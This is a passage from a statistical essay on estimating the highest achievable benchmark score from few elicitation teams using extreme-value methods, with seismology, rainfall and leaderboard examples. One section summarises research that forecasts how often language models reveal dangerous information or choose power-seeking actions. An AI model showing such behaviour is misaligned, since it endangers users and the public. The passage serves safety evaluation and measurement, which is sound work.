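The ten-particle case, of a kind Cacciari calls ambiguous, shows another weakness. Two optimisers reached the same best value of 0.485275, one in 5 of its 500 runs and the other in 3, which suggests that nothing higher exists. Yet the 68 percent intervals for the maximum ran from 0.485307 to 0.485372 for one optimiser and from 0.485279 to 0.485292 for the other. Both intervals lie entirely above 0.485275, and they don't overlap, although both optimisers were maximising the same function.

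A smooth prior gives zero probability to the endpoint being exactly the best score so far, so an analyst who thinks the best team may already have reached the limit has to give that possibility its own share of the prior. For the twelve scores, suppose that share is one half and the other half is spread evenly from 78 to 100. If ξ = −1, the five scores above 65.5 raise the probability that 78 is the limit to 88 percent. If ξ = −½, they lower it to zero, because the density of such a tail is zero at its endpoint.

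## Forecasting further attempts instead of an endpoint

With or without a prior, twelve scores leave the endpoint very uncertain. Some statisticians conclude that the endpoint is the wrong target, since nobody will make infinitely many attempts. If another 12 or 100 teams are likely to test the model, one can instead forecast the best score among them.

### The argument against endpoints

Seismologists have debated this choice because engineers and insurers want to know the largest earthquake a region can produce. *New Approach to the Characterization of Mmax* calls that maximum ill-defined because it isn't tied to a period of time. It is also hard to explain why an earthquake very slightly larger than the maximum should be impossible. The paper accepts that a limit exists, because the Earth is finite, but this difficulty makes it doubtful that anyone can say exactly where the limit lies.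 Similarly, if the endpoint for the twelve teams were 84, it would be hard to say what stops a team from getting one more question right.

An endpoint can also be much harder to estimate precisely than a level that the future maximum will probably stay below. Pisarenko, Sornette and colleagues (2008), in *Characterization of the Tail of the Distribution of Earthquake Magnitudes*, simulated 500 samples from a GPD with a shape of −0.1 and an endpoint at magnitude 9.5. The middle 68 percent of the endpoint estimates ran from 8.25 to 12.15, and one estimate was 17.7. From the same samples, they estimated the magnitude that the largest earthquake in a fixed future period has a 97 percent chance of staying below. Its true value was 7.25, and the middle 68 percent of estimates ran from 7.03 to 7.42.

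As the estimated shape approaches zero, the endpoint estimate grows without limit, while a forecast for a fixed period approaches a finite value. Forecasts therefore have less of an advantage when the tail is shorter, as in the method-of-moments fit to the twelve scores (ξ = −0.52).

A similar change is under way in flood protection. For more than 75 years, US engineers have designed dams and nuclear plants for the largest rainfall they considered possible. The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* recommends instead using a rainfall depth with an extremely low probability of being exceeded, without assuming that rainfall has an upper bound. Benchmark scores do have an upper bound, so the case against estimating their endpoints has to rest on how useful and stable the estimates are.

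### Return levels

The return level for N further attempts is the score that they exceed once on average. Suppose that a share ζ of all scores lies above the threshold u and that a GPD describes the excesses. One attempt then exceeds u + y with probability ζ(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ). Setting this equal to 1/N and solving for u + y gives

return level = u − (σ/ξ) · [1 − (Nζ)^ξ].

For negative ξ, the square bracket approaches 1 as N grows, and the return level approaches the endpoint.

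Six of the twelve scores lie above 64, so ζ is ½. With the moment estimates ξ = −0.52 and σ = 9.98, the return level is 75.7 for 12 further attempts, 80.8 for 100 and 82.6 for 1,000. The endpoint is 83.4.

The best of 12 further attempts has a 65 percent chance of exceeding the return level for 12 attempts, so that level is not a forecast of the best score. This is why it can be below 78, which one of the first 12 teams has already scored. Pisarenko and colleagues give a more general formula for the level that the best of the further attempts stays below with a chosen probability q. It replaces Nζ with Nζ/log(1/q), so the return level is the case q = 1/e, or 37 percent. For 12 further attempts, the best score has an even chance of exceeding 77.0 and a 5 percent chance of exceeding 81.7. For 100 attempts, the corresponding scores are 81.2 and 82.8.

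If 24 attempts come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best. Before any scores are known, the second 12 therefore have an even chance of beating the best of the first 12, and this forecast needs no tail model. The GPD fitted to the observed scores gives a 40 percent chance of beating 78.

Estimating a return level doesn't require separating the effect of the method from the effect of luck, as estimating an endpoint does. Luck will affect further attempts in the same way it affected the first twelve, so a forecast of observed scores can include both effects.

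### How much steadier the forecasts are

The four ways of fitting a GPD to the six scores above 64 disagree much less about return levels over short horizons than about the endpoint:

| Fit | 12 further attempts | 100 | 1,000 | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, with ξ no lower than −1 | 75.7 | 77.7 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| Method of moments | 75.7 | 80.8 | 82.6 | 83.4 |
| Probability-weighted moments | 75.8 | 83.1 | 86.9 | 90.1 |
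| Maximum product of spacings | about 77 | about 87 | about 93 | about 102 |
| Method of moments, without the 78 | 72.5 | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.7 |

The four methods' forecasts agree to within about a point and a half for 12 further attempts but differ by about nine points for 100. The forecasts for 12 attempts stay within the range of scores that teams have already reached, so the assumed form of the tail hardly matters for them.

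The last row gives a harsher test by leaving out the best team. The return level would then be about 3 points lower for 12 attempts, nearly 6 lower for 100 and 7 lower for 1,000, while the endpoint would be nearly 8 lower. The level for 1,000 attempts is therefore hardly steadier than the endpoint. Forecasting is clearly better if an analyst expects another dozen attempts, but it is of little help if they expect a thousand.

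### Forecasting a language model's worst responses

The main application to language models concerns unwanted behaviours that are too rare to show up in ordinary tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* measures, for each prompt, the probability p that the model responds with a given behaviour, such as revealing dangerous information or choosing actions that increase its own power. The prompt with the highest p corresponds to the best team.

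The method transforms each probability p to −log(−log p), which maps 0.5 to 0.37, 0.9 to 2.25, 0.999 to 6.9 and 1 to infinity. For each of the ten largest transformed values, it takes the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. It fits a straight line to these ten points by least squares and extends the line to where the share is one in n. The transformed value there, converted back to a probability, is the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

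The main experiments used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, for four Claude models. The paper compares the line with a log-normal model, which fits a normal distribution to all the transformed values instead of only the largest. For requests for dangerous information, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten for the line (a factor of about 50) and 2.4 for the log-normal model (a factor of about 250). The line's forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time.

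In safety testing, underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. The line was too low in 34 percent of cases and the log-normal model in 72 percent. Going from 100 to 1,000 prompts reduced the line's average error by 0.68 powers of ten, compared with 0.08 for the log-normal model. Both did much better on multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, with average errors of 0.06 powers of ten for the line and 0.12 for the log-normal model.

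These results support extrapolating from the tail instead of from the whole distribution, but they are less encouraging about precision. An error by a factor of 50 can be tolerable for a probability that might be one in a thousand or one in a billion. A forecast that imprecise would not be useful for a score known to lie between 78 and 100. The conditions were also better than with teams, because even the smallest test had 100 prompts and the same procedure generated the test prompts and the later ones.

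### What the transformation assumes

A straight line on the transformed scale implies a definite endpoint on the original one. If ψ is the transformed value and the line has slope −c, the share of prompts above ψ is Ce^(−cψ) for some constant C. Since e^(−ψ) equals −log p, this share is C(−log p)^c, which is close to C(1 − p)^c when p is near 1. That is a short tail with shape −1/c, and it ends at exactly 1. The method therefore estimates the shape from the data but assumes that the endpoint is the limit of the scale. Using the logit, another common transformation of percentages, involves the same assumption about the endpoint.

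This is plausible for prompts, since some prompt may well make a behaviour almost certain. The paper's own argument for the straight line is an analogy with language model training, where performance improves predictably with more optimisation. Trying more prompts is also a form of optimisation, so the highest probability might also rise predictably.

For team scores, assuming that the tail runs all the way to 100 fixes the highest achievable score in advance. Applied to the six best of the twelve scores, the method gives a slope of −3.4 and hence a shape of about −0.30. It forecasts 77.5 for 12 further attempts, 87.3 for 100 and 93.4 for 1,000. The forecast for 12 attempts is within two points of the corresponding return level from the moment fit, but the forecast for 1,000 is almost 11 points higher. The difference comes mostly from the assumed maximum of 100, which is wrong if some answer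 keys are wrong.

### Tests and alternatives from 2026

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the straight-line forecast for one behaviour, beginning a response with an offensive word, on real user prompts marked as toxic. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

They also split the forecast error into three parts. The first is random variation in the highest test values, which tends to make forecasts too high when the line is fitted to ten points. This may be why the original experiments produced more overestimates than underestimates. The second is curvature. The forecast is too high if the tail on the transformed scale thins out faster than a straight line implies, as it does when the endpoint lies below the limit of the scale. The third arises when a rare kind of prompt is missing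 from the test but appears later, which makes the forecast too low, possibly by a lot. In elicitation, the equivalent would be a tool that only one team in twenty uses. Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to fine-tune the model until its tail is easier to forecast, which isn't possible with a population of teams.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead improve how each probability is measured. Finding a rare answer by ordinary sampling takes many samples, so they build an unsafe version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They then reweight its answers by how likely the original model was to produce them. The resulting estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

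They forecast the worst of n unseen prompts without a tail model, by estimating F from counts of the tested prompts and raising it to the power n. They tested this on 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests, using 30 percent of them to predict the other 70 percent, and the predictions were reliable. But the split was random, so most requests probably had rewordings in both parts, and there were little more than twice as many new prompts as tested ones. Counting also gives no chance to any value above the highest one observed. For the twelve scores, this method gives a 65 percent chance that at least one of 12 further attempts beats 75, and a zero percent chance that any beats 78.

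Other work forecasts how many problems a model will solve given k tries at each. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each try, its probability of solving it within k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual method, which fits a straight line to the logarithms of k and of the success rate. The failure rate may be the sum of a large term that shrinks quickly as k grows and a small one that shrinks slowly. A test with few tries then shows mainly the first term, but the second determines the result for large k. Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a Beta distribution to the problems' success probabilities, and their forecasts came closer than the usual method's to the results of 10,000 tries per problem.

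Forecasting further attempts also relies on assumptions that the data can't confirm. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n tries per problem only partly determine the success rate for more than n tries, however many problems the benchmark contains. Suppose a model tries every problem once and solves half of them. It might have a 50 percent chance on every problem, in which case a second try would raise the share solved to 75 percent. Or it might always solve one half and never the other, in which case further tries would add nothing. A single try per problem cannot distinguish these cases. Forecasts over a short horizon depend less on such assumptions.

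### When people need the endpoint

Some decisions do depend on the maximum possible value. Beirlant, Kijko and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the maximum possible earthquake magnitude using extreme value methodology*, studied earthquakes caused by gas extraction at Groningen in the Netherlands. They write that local authorities, engineers, disaster agencies and insurers all need to know the maximum possible magnitude. They knew of forecasts for stated periods but chose not to make one. They also have a physical reason to expect a limit, since an earthquake's magnitude depends on the size of the fault, and faults are finite.

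Bommer, van Elk and Zoback report in *Estimating the maximum magnitude of induced earthquakes in the Groningen gas field* that the Dutch government closed the field in October 2023, citing the threat of larger earthquakes. Beliefs about the maximum can therefore matter a great deal, but the maximum is still hard to estimate. At a workshop in 2016, experts' estimates for Groningen ranged from magnitude 3.8 to 5.0. By the formula that Beirlant and colleagues use, a magnitude 5.0 earthquake releases about 60 times as much energy as a magnitude 3.8 earthquake.

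Pisarenko and colleagues reply that forecasting loses nothing, because a long enough period and a q close enough to 1 bring the forecast arbitrarily close to the endpoint. The formula does allow this, but such a forecast is about as unstable as the endpoint estimate. This is a serious problem for a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Once the weights are public, anyone can keep trying new methods on the model, so the developer cannot specify the number of further attempts and needs a forecast that extends beyond the short horizons at which twelve scores give steady results.

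## How many scores an endpoint estimate needs

Twelve scores can support a forecast for a dozen further attempts, but an endpoint estimate is a forecast for an unlimited number of attempts, and statisticians disagree about how much data that takes. Zhigljavsky asks for more than 15 data points in total, while Belzile and Davison ask for at least about 20 above the threshold. The number needed depends mostly on the tail's shape parameter ξ. A few dozen scores may be plenty if the tail stops abruptly, but no published elicitation exercise has had enough teams to estimate the endpoint of a tail that thins out slowly.

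### Why small errors in the shape matter

The endpoint u − σ/ξ changes with ξ at the rate σ/ξ², so the same error in ξ moves the endpoint much more when ξ is close to zero. With a threshold u of 70 and a σ of 5 points, a ξ of −0.5 puts the endpoint at 80, and an error of 0.1 in ξ moves it by about 2 points. A ξ of −0.2 puts the endpoint at 95, and the same error moves it by about 12 points at that rate. The actual change depends on the direction of the error, since a ξ of −0.3 puts the endpoint at 86.7 and a ξ of −0.1 puts it at 120.

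Errors in the scale offset part of this, because a fit that makes ξ too negative usually makes σ too large. For maximum likelihood in large samples, the standard error of ξ is (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of scores above the threshold. Combining this with the error in σ gives the standard error of the endpoint:

σ(1 + ξ)√(1 + 2ξ) / (ξ²√k), for ξ between −0.5 and 0.

The table gives the k required for a standard error of two points when σ = 5. The last column assumes that the shape is known from theory.

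| Shape ξ | Endpoint | Scores needed above the threshold | The same, if the shape is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 95.0 | 1,500 | 94 |
| −0.3 | 86.7 | 150 | 28 |
| −0.4 | 82.5 | 18 | 8 |

These numbers understate how many scores are needed. They count only the scores above the threshold, so the total is twice as large if half of the teams lie above it. With σ = 10, roughly the value from the moment fit to scores above 64, every entry is four times as large. The formula also assumes large samples, so the smallest entries are the least reliable. Even a standard error of two points gives a 95 percent interval about eight points wide, while the best score is only 22 points below the cap.

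### How slowly the best score catches up

An analyst who distrusts extrapolation could wait for more teams to submit scores and watch the best score rise. The typical gap between the best of n scores and the endpoint is proportional to n^ξ. Ten times as many scores therefore reduce the gap to 63 percent of its former size if ξ = −0.2, 32 percent if ξ = −0.5 and 10 percent if ξ = −1.

If the best of 12 teams typically falls 12 points short of the endpoint, the best of 120 would fall short by 7.6, 3.8 or 1.2 points, depending on which of these shapes is right.

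Endpoint estimates are therefore least reliable where they would be most useful. When the shape parameter is near −1, the best of a dozen scores is already a good guide to the endpoint, but when it is near −0.2, an estimate would add a lot and requires hundreds of scores or more.

A dozen scores can't show which case applies. In *Estimation of the Generalized Extreme-Value Distribution*, Hosking, Wallis and Wood (1984) simulated a test of whether the shape is zero, using samples of 50 maxima. The test detected a short tail in only 49 percent of samples when the true shape was −0.2, and in 83 percent when it was −0.3.

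### Leaving out one team

We can test the estimate by leaving out the highest of the twelve scores, 78.0. The five remaining scores above 64 exceed that threshold by 1.5, 3.0, 4.5, 7.0 and 9.5 points, with a mean of 5.10 and a variance of 10.18. The method of moments then gives ξ = −0.78 and σ = 9.07, so the estimated endpoint is 64 + 9.07/0.78, or about 75.7. The omitted score is more than two points above this estimate.

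The other five scores can be left out in the same way:

| Score left out | ξ | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.52 | 83.4 |
| 65.5 | −1.03 | 79.0 |
| 67.0 | −0.67 | 82.2 |
| 68.5 | −0.47 | 86.0 |
| 71.0 | −0.29 | 92.7 |
| 73.5 | −0.25 | 94.4 |
| 78.0 | −0.78 | 75.7 |

The second-best team's score affects the estimate as much as the best team's. Removing its 73.5 raises the estimated limit by 11 points, because the 78 is then further ahead of the rest and the tail looks longer. The jackknife, a standard formula that converts the spread of such results into a standard error, gives about 15 points. The jackknife is crude with six scores, but a better method probably couldn't produce a precise estimate from this table either.

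Probability-weighted moments do slightly better when the best team is missing. They give an endpoint of 78.4, which allows for a score of 78, but they gave 90.1 with all six scores.

The test is fair because someone who estimates a limit is asking about a team that beats all the earlier ones, even though a surprise like this is not typical. If teams enter in random order, the last of twelve is the best only one time in twelve.

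### Simulations with small samples

An invented example might be unlucky, so it helps to look at studies that draw thousands of samples from a known distribution.

Hosking and colleagues fitted a GEV to 1,000 samples for each of several shapes and sample sizes. With 15 maxima and a true shape of −0.2, the estimated shape had a standard deviation of 0.20 with probability-weighted moments and 0.31 with maximum likelihood. Even with the smaller figure, the range within one standard deviation of the true shape runs from −0.4 to zero. With the threshold of 70 and σ = 5 from above, a shape of −0.4 puts the endpoint at 82.5, while a shape of zero means there is no endpoint. With 50 maxima, the standard deviations fell to 0.10 and 0.11, respectively. The comparison makes maximum likelihood look better than it is, because the study dropped samples in which the program found no solution.

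Such failures used to be common. *Some Parameter Estimators in the Generalized Pareto Model* (Ashkar and Tatsambon, 2007) cites a 1987 report by Hosking and Wallis that their program for fitting a GPD failed in more than 41 percent of samples of 15 and more than 14 percent of samples of 25, at a shape of −0.4. The program itself caused many of these failures. Ashkar and Tatsambon used a newer algorithm on samples of the same sizes, and it never failed. *On Determining the Distribution of a Goodness-of-Fit Test Statistic* (2021) reports failures in about 0.35 percent of fits to samples of 24, but the shapes it used, 0.25 and −0.10, are easier to fit.

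Better software doesn't remove the underlying problem, though. *Elemental unbiased estimators for the Generalized Pareto tail* (2013) notes that the likelihood sometimes has no local maximum. The six scores above 64 are such a case. A program that always returns an answer will return one for these scores too, and its output may not show that the maximum was missing.

The moment methods always give an answer, but it may contradict the data. Ashkar and Tatsambon counted how often the fitted endpoint lay below a value in the very sample used for the fit:

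| True shape | Method | 15 excesses | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | Moments | 4.8% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| −0.1 | Probability-weighted moments | 8.1% | 5.8% | 2.8% |
| −0.4 | Moments | 13.5% | 15.0% | 15.9% |
| −0.4 | Probability-weighted moments | 16.7% | 19.9% | 21.8% |

With more data, the estimated endpoint stops falling below the best observed score when the shape parameter is −0.1, but not when it is −0.4. The tail is shorter at −0.4, and the best score approaches the true endpoint almost as fast as the estimate improves, so some estimates still fall below that score. Maximum likelihood never produced such an estimate, because it gives zero likelihood to any endpoint below an observed value.

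The same study measured the error in estimating an easier target, the 99th percentile of the excesses. With 15 excesses and a shape of −0.2, the typical error was 29 to 35 percent of the true value, depending on the method. If the true value is 15 points, that is an error of about five points. With 100 excesses, the typical error was 11 to 14 percent.

Small samples also bias the estimates, in a direction that depends on the method. In simulations with 20 to 50 excesses, Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, found that maximum likelihood tends to make the GPD shape too negative. An upward bias in the scale partly compensates, but extrapolation far into the tail still tends to underestimate the extremes. Probability-weighted moments have the opposite bias in short tails. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, samples of 15 with a true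 shape of −0.4 gave an average estimate of about −0.29, which would raise the estimated endpoint. The methods differed in the same direction on the twelve scores, where maximum likelihood gave an endpoint of 78.0 and probability-weighted moments gave 90.1. Averaging the two may therefore be reasonable, but nobody has shown that it is correct.

### A hundred draws are not enough either

Krakauer (2024), in *Extending the Blended Generalized Extreme Value Distribution*, drew 100 samples of 100 values each from a GEV with a shape parameter of −0.2 and an endpoint of 5, and fitted a GEV to each by maximum likelihood. The median estimate of the endpoint was 4.70, so more than half of the estimates were too low. The lowest was 2.83, which about 1.5 percent of further draws from the same distribution would exceed.

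In a second simulation, Krakauer added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every value. The resulting distribution has no upper limit, yet the fits still had a negative shape parameter, and their median endpoint was 5.00. That happens to be the endpoint of the original values, but someone who saw only the fits could not tell whether the distribution had an upper limit. The noise was about as large as the spread of the original values. Luck on a 200-question benchmark is smaller relative to the differences between the twelve teams, so it should affect their fit less.

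Krakauer also forecast the next year's hottest temperature at 100 places around the world, using 30 to 83 years of records and allowing for global warming. In 33 of 5,400 forecasts, the actual maximum exceeded the upper limit of the fitted distribution. This low rate understates how unreliable the limits are, because a limit can fail only in a year that sets a new record, and most years do not. Krakauer's remedy is to blend the upper tail into one without an endpoint, which means no longer estimating one.

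With long tails, even 100 values above the threshold can be too few. In simulations from *A general estimator for the right endpoint*, the likelihood and moment estimates at a shape parameter of −0.2 stabilized only when they used about 300 of the 1,000 draws.

### How many teams take part

Real elicitation exercises are small. The first contest that Petrov and Volkov describe had six AI teams with seven agents, and the second had two teams with four agents. Recruitment was hard, even with $7,500 in prizes. Palisade invited 14 organizations to the first contest (nine security startups, three research groups and two AI developers), and two accepted. The other three outside teams came forward on their own.

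The closest match to the twelve-team example is a 2025 contest on industrial maintenance tasks, in which every team had to use the same model, Llama 3 70B. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) report in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* that 149 teams registered but only 24 scored above zero. Twenty teams have a planning score, 13 have an execution score, and 11 completed both. If half of the scores lie above the threshold, a fit would use ten planning scores or six execution scores. If the same share of registered teams produced scores, reaching the recommended 20 above the threshold would have required about 300 registered teams for planning and about 460 for execution.

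Larger events exist, but their results reflect human skill as well as elicitation. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 120 teams with AI agents attempted at least one of 36 challenges in a contest called NeuroGrid. People oversaw the agents. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 54 teams registered 93 agent accounts at a 2026 event, but only 46 of the accounts were active, and the agents worked inside human teams. Even with 60 scores above a threshold, the formula given earlier implies a standard error of about 10 points for a shape of −0.2 and 3 points for −0.3, if σ is 5.

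Fields with better estimates use far more data. The hyperparameter searches had 1,024 runs each, and the study of ultimate 100-metre records used 25,244 sprint times.

### Counting submissions instead of teams

Teams usually submit more than once, so an analyst could enlarge the sample by counting every submission. In the maintenance contest, this would raise the number of scores from about 25, one per team, to 234, one per finished submission.

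Most of that gain is illusory if a team's submissions resemble each other. Suppose that each of n teams makes m submissions, and that the scores of any two submissions from one team have correlation ρ. The average of all nm scores is then only as precise as the average of

nm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent scores. With 12 teams, 20 submissions each and ρ = 0.5, the 240 scores are worth 23 independent ones. With ρ = 0.8 they are worth 15. No number of submissions can raise the figure above n/ρ, which is 24 in the first case. The formula applies to averages, and the tail may behave better or worse, depending on whether a team's best submissions cluster together.

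The code from the maintenance contest suggests that hundreds of submissions would sample the same few ideas repeatedly. Patel and colleagues sorted 331 code files by similarity. Three approaches accounted for 80 percent of the planning files. Four accounted for 88 percent of the execution files, and all four were variations on catching bad intermediate outputs and redirecting them. A planning entry equivalent to the organisers' starter template tied for the best public score, 8 of 11 tasks, as did an entry with a prompt twelve times as long.

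Luck also raises the top scores when teams submit repeatedly. The organisers ran each team's best public submission on 11 hidden tasks. The average fell from 54.0 to 42.7 percent in planning, but by only 1.4 points in execution. Harder hidden tasks may explain some of the planning drop, but selecting the luckiest of many tries would also cause a drop.

Hydrologists face a similar problem because a single storm can bring several days of heavy rain. Early users of the peaks-over-threshold method kept only the largest value in each cluster. Treating each team as a cluster would leave one score per team and bring the sample back to twelve.

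Spreading the same number of submissions over more teams gives a better estimate of the limit across teams. With ρ = 0.5, 240 submissions from 40 teams are equivalent to about 69 independent scores, three times as many as if they came from 12 teams.

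## What the cap, ties and scoring errors do to the fit

Adding teams helps only if their scores behave like draws from a smooth distribution. Benchmark scores move in steps, include some luck and depend on answer keys that may be wrong. With 200 questions the steps hardly matter, and luck shifts the estimated endpoint by a few points. Errors in the answer key are a bigger problem, because they can set the endpoint regardless of how good the model is.

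### Scores that move in steps

A benchmark of 200 questions has 201 possible scores. Suppose that 84 is the highest score any team can reach, and that each team has a one in twenty chance of reaching it. Among 100 teams, the chance that at least one scores 84 is 99.4 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as more teams take part. The maximum therefore converges to 84, and no rescaling can turn a constant into a GEV. The theorem behind the GPD also fails, because every score above a threshold of 83.5 is exactly 84, so the excesses are all equal.

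The maximum of counts with no upper limit can also lack a limiting distribution. *Oscillations for order statistics of some discrete processes* (2020) gives the example of the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts. For any large number of Poisson draws, the largest is almost always one of two values.

A continuous curve can still be a good approximation if the steps are small compared with the spread of the tail. In *Discrete Extremes*, Hitz, Davis and Samorodnitsky (2017) compare the ordinary GPD with a discrete version, which gives each whole number k the probability that a GPD puts between k and k + 1. In one simulation, they drew 8,000 values from a distribution with shape 0.5, rounded them down to whole numbers and fitted the roughly 700 values at or above the threshold. Over 500 repetitions, the discrete version gave an average shape of 0.49. The ordinary GPD gave 8.27 without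 the usual half-step correction and 0.37 with it.

The scale in that simulation was only about 1.2 steps. For the frequencies of common English words, where the scale is about 22 steps, the discrete fit and the corrected continuous fit both gave a shape of 0.88. For the lengths of long French words, where the scale is 1.4 steps, the discrete fit gave a shape of 0.02, which implies that word length has no limit, while the corrected continuous fit gave −0.04, which implies that it does.

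The twelve scores meet this standard, because the moment fit above 64 has a scale of about 10 points, or 20 steps of half a point. On a benchmark with 11 questions, the same scale would be 1.1 steps. Hitz and colleagues' theory covers only tails without an upper limit, but they mention a further simulation with a negative shape that supports the same conclusion.

Treating the scores as rounded values also removes one problem with maximum likelihood. Each score now contributes a probability, which cannot exceed 1, so the likelihood cannot grow without bound. For the six scores above 64, it has a maximum at a shape of about −1.2 and an endpoint of 78.25, the upper edge of the interval that rounds to 78. The estimated highest possible score, after rounding, is therefore still the best score so far, so rounding did not cause that result.

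### Four teams tied at 72.73

Large scoring steps produced many ties in the industrial maintenance contest. Each of its 11 public tasks was worth about 9.09 points, and a team either passed a task or failed it. Patel and colleagues report that the 20 teams with planning scores had only eight different scores, and that four teams tied for first at 72.73, or 8 tasks out of 11.

A tail fit to those four scores is uninformative because their variance is zero. For any threshold below 72.73, the method of moments gives a shape of minus infinity and an endpoint of exactly 72.73. With a threshold at the tied score, the moment estimator based on logarithms is undefined because it divides zero by zero.

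Analysts of athletics records also face ties, because many athletes share a personal best when times are recorded to a hundredth of a second. They commonly spread the tied results evenly over the interval that rounds to the recorded value. For m tied athletes, they divide the interval into m equal parts and place one result in the middle of each. If four sprinters share a time of 10.05 seconds, their smoothed times lie between 10.045 and 10.055, a tiny change compared with the differences between sprinters.

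In the maintenance contest, the corresponding interval runs from 68.18 to 77.27. Smoothing would put the four teams at 69.3, 71.6, 73.9 and 76.1. The method of moments, with a threshold at the lower edge of the interval, then gives a shape of −0.70 and an endpoint of 79.2. Because all of the spread comes from the smoothing rule, this estimate depends only on the width of the interval and the number of tied teams, even though it looks reasonable.

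More questions or partial credit for incomplete answers would reduce the problem. A few ties on a long benchmark need no special treatment. With 200 questions, twelve teams with the same spread as in the example would produce about one tied pair on average.

### Luck at the top of the table

If the 200 questions count as a random sample from a larger pool, a score near 78 percent has a standard error of

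√(0.78 × 0.22 / 200) = 0.029,

or 2.9 points. The team at the top of a table is usually both good and lucky, so its score tends to overstate how good its method is. Suppose that all twelve teams had methods that average 75 percent, with independent luck. The best of them would score about 80 on average, although no method is better than 75.

*Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (Møllersen and Holsbø, 2023) illustrates the effect with programs that guess the results of 20 coin flips. Each program has a 0.02 percent chance of guessing at least 18 correctly, but among 1,000 independent programs, the chance that at least one does so is 18 percent. If one did, the organisers of such a contest might believe that someone can predict coin flips.

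They then simulate 1,000 classifiers that are each right 90 percent of the time. The top score averages 91.7 percent on 3,000 test items and 92.9 percent on 1,000. The top score overstates accuracy by less if the classifiers differ in quality, because the weak ones have little chance of winning. The overstatement also shrinks if the classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, as teams that share a model probably do. With both changes, the top score on 3,000 items averages 91.0 percent, while the best classifier's true accuracy is still about 90 percent.

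Møllersen and Holsbø also propose a correction, which moves the observed scores closer together until simulated contests produce the same top score as the real one. For a contest with 3,558 teams, it lowers the best accuracy from 91.2 to 90.5 percent. The correction was too small in their simulations. With 1,000 identical, independent classifiers, it lowered the average top score only from 91.7 to 91.3 percent, when the correct value was 90 percent.

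*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect on public language-model leaderboards, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. Each SWE-bench Verified entry combines a model with agent software, so part of the variation in scores comes from elicitation. Three of the top seven entries in the paper's snapshot use Claude 4.5 Opus with different software, and score 79.2, 79.2 and 76.8 percent.

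To estimate the winner's luck, they draw 268 problems at random, with repeats allowed, rank all 173 entries on this sample, and record how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They repeat this thousands of times, average the differences, and multiply by √(268/500), because luck matters less on the larger set. The top score is overstated by an estimated 0.9 points, so they lower it from 79.2 to 78.3. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

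Across 14 benchmarks, the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and the largest was for a benchmark with only 50 tasks. In a simulation with known true scores, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high before the correction and 0.21 points too high after it. The overstatement falls with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

These adjustments estimate how well the winner would do on new tasks of the same kind. If the goal is instead the highest achievable score on one fixed set of 200 questions, the choice of questions does not count as luck, and only the variation between repeated runs matters. Teams can reduce that variation by averaging several runs of each method. Averaging nine independent runs would cut a standard deviation of three points to one. Xu and colleagues say that variation between runs needs a separate assessment.

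### What luck does to the endpoint

Luck also pushes the endpoint of measured scores above the endpoint of the methods' average scores. If every question has the same chance of being answered correctly, a team whose method averages exactly 80 percent scores 83 percent or more in about one run in six.

The twelve scores can be roughly corrected for luck, which could account for about 11 of their variance of 54. If luck widens the distribution without changing its shape, the methods' averages have a standard deviation of 6.5 points instead of 7.3. Narrowing the moment fit by the same proportion lowers its endpoint from 83.4 to about 81.4. Predicting the best team's own average requires pulling its score further towards the mean, from 78 to about 75.3.

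The assumption about the form is the weak part because luck is roughly normal, which blurs any sharp edge in the distribution of averages. The noisy quadratic avoids this assumption by including a separate term for luck, but it needs a theory of the tail.

Luck can have a much larger effect than this on short benchmarks. With 11 tasks, a score of 72.73 in the maintenance contest has a standard error of about 13 points. The leading team on the public execution tasks fell from 72.73 to 45.45 on the hidden ones, while two other teams rose from 45.45 to 63.64. Patel and colleagues found no significant correlation between public and hidden execution scores. An endpoint computed from the public scores would have been weak evidence of what these teams' agents could do on other tasks.

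### Faulty tests and the scoring ceiling

Averaging over repeated runs reduces the effect of luck but not of errors in the benchmark. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found that 40 of 60 language-model benchmarks had documented quality problems, including wrong answers, ambiguous questions and overlap with training data.

In SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-studied cases, models try to fix faults in real software, and automatic tests check the fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, out of 500, that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the audited problems, or about 82.

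Most of the flawed tests reject correct work. One test imports the function get_annotation, which isn't named in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Other tests check for features that aren't in the description. If nobody could pass any of the 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent.

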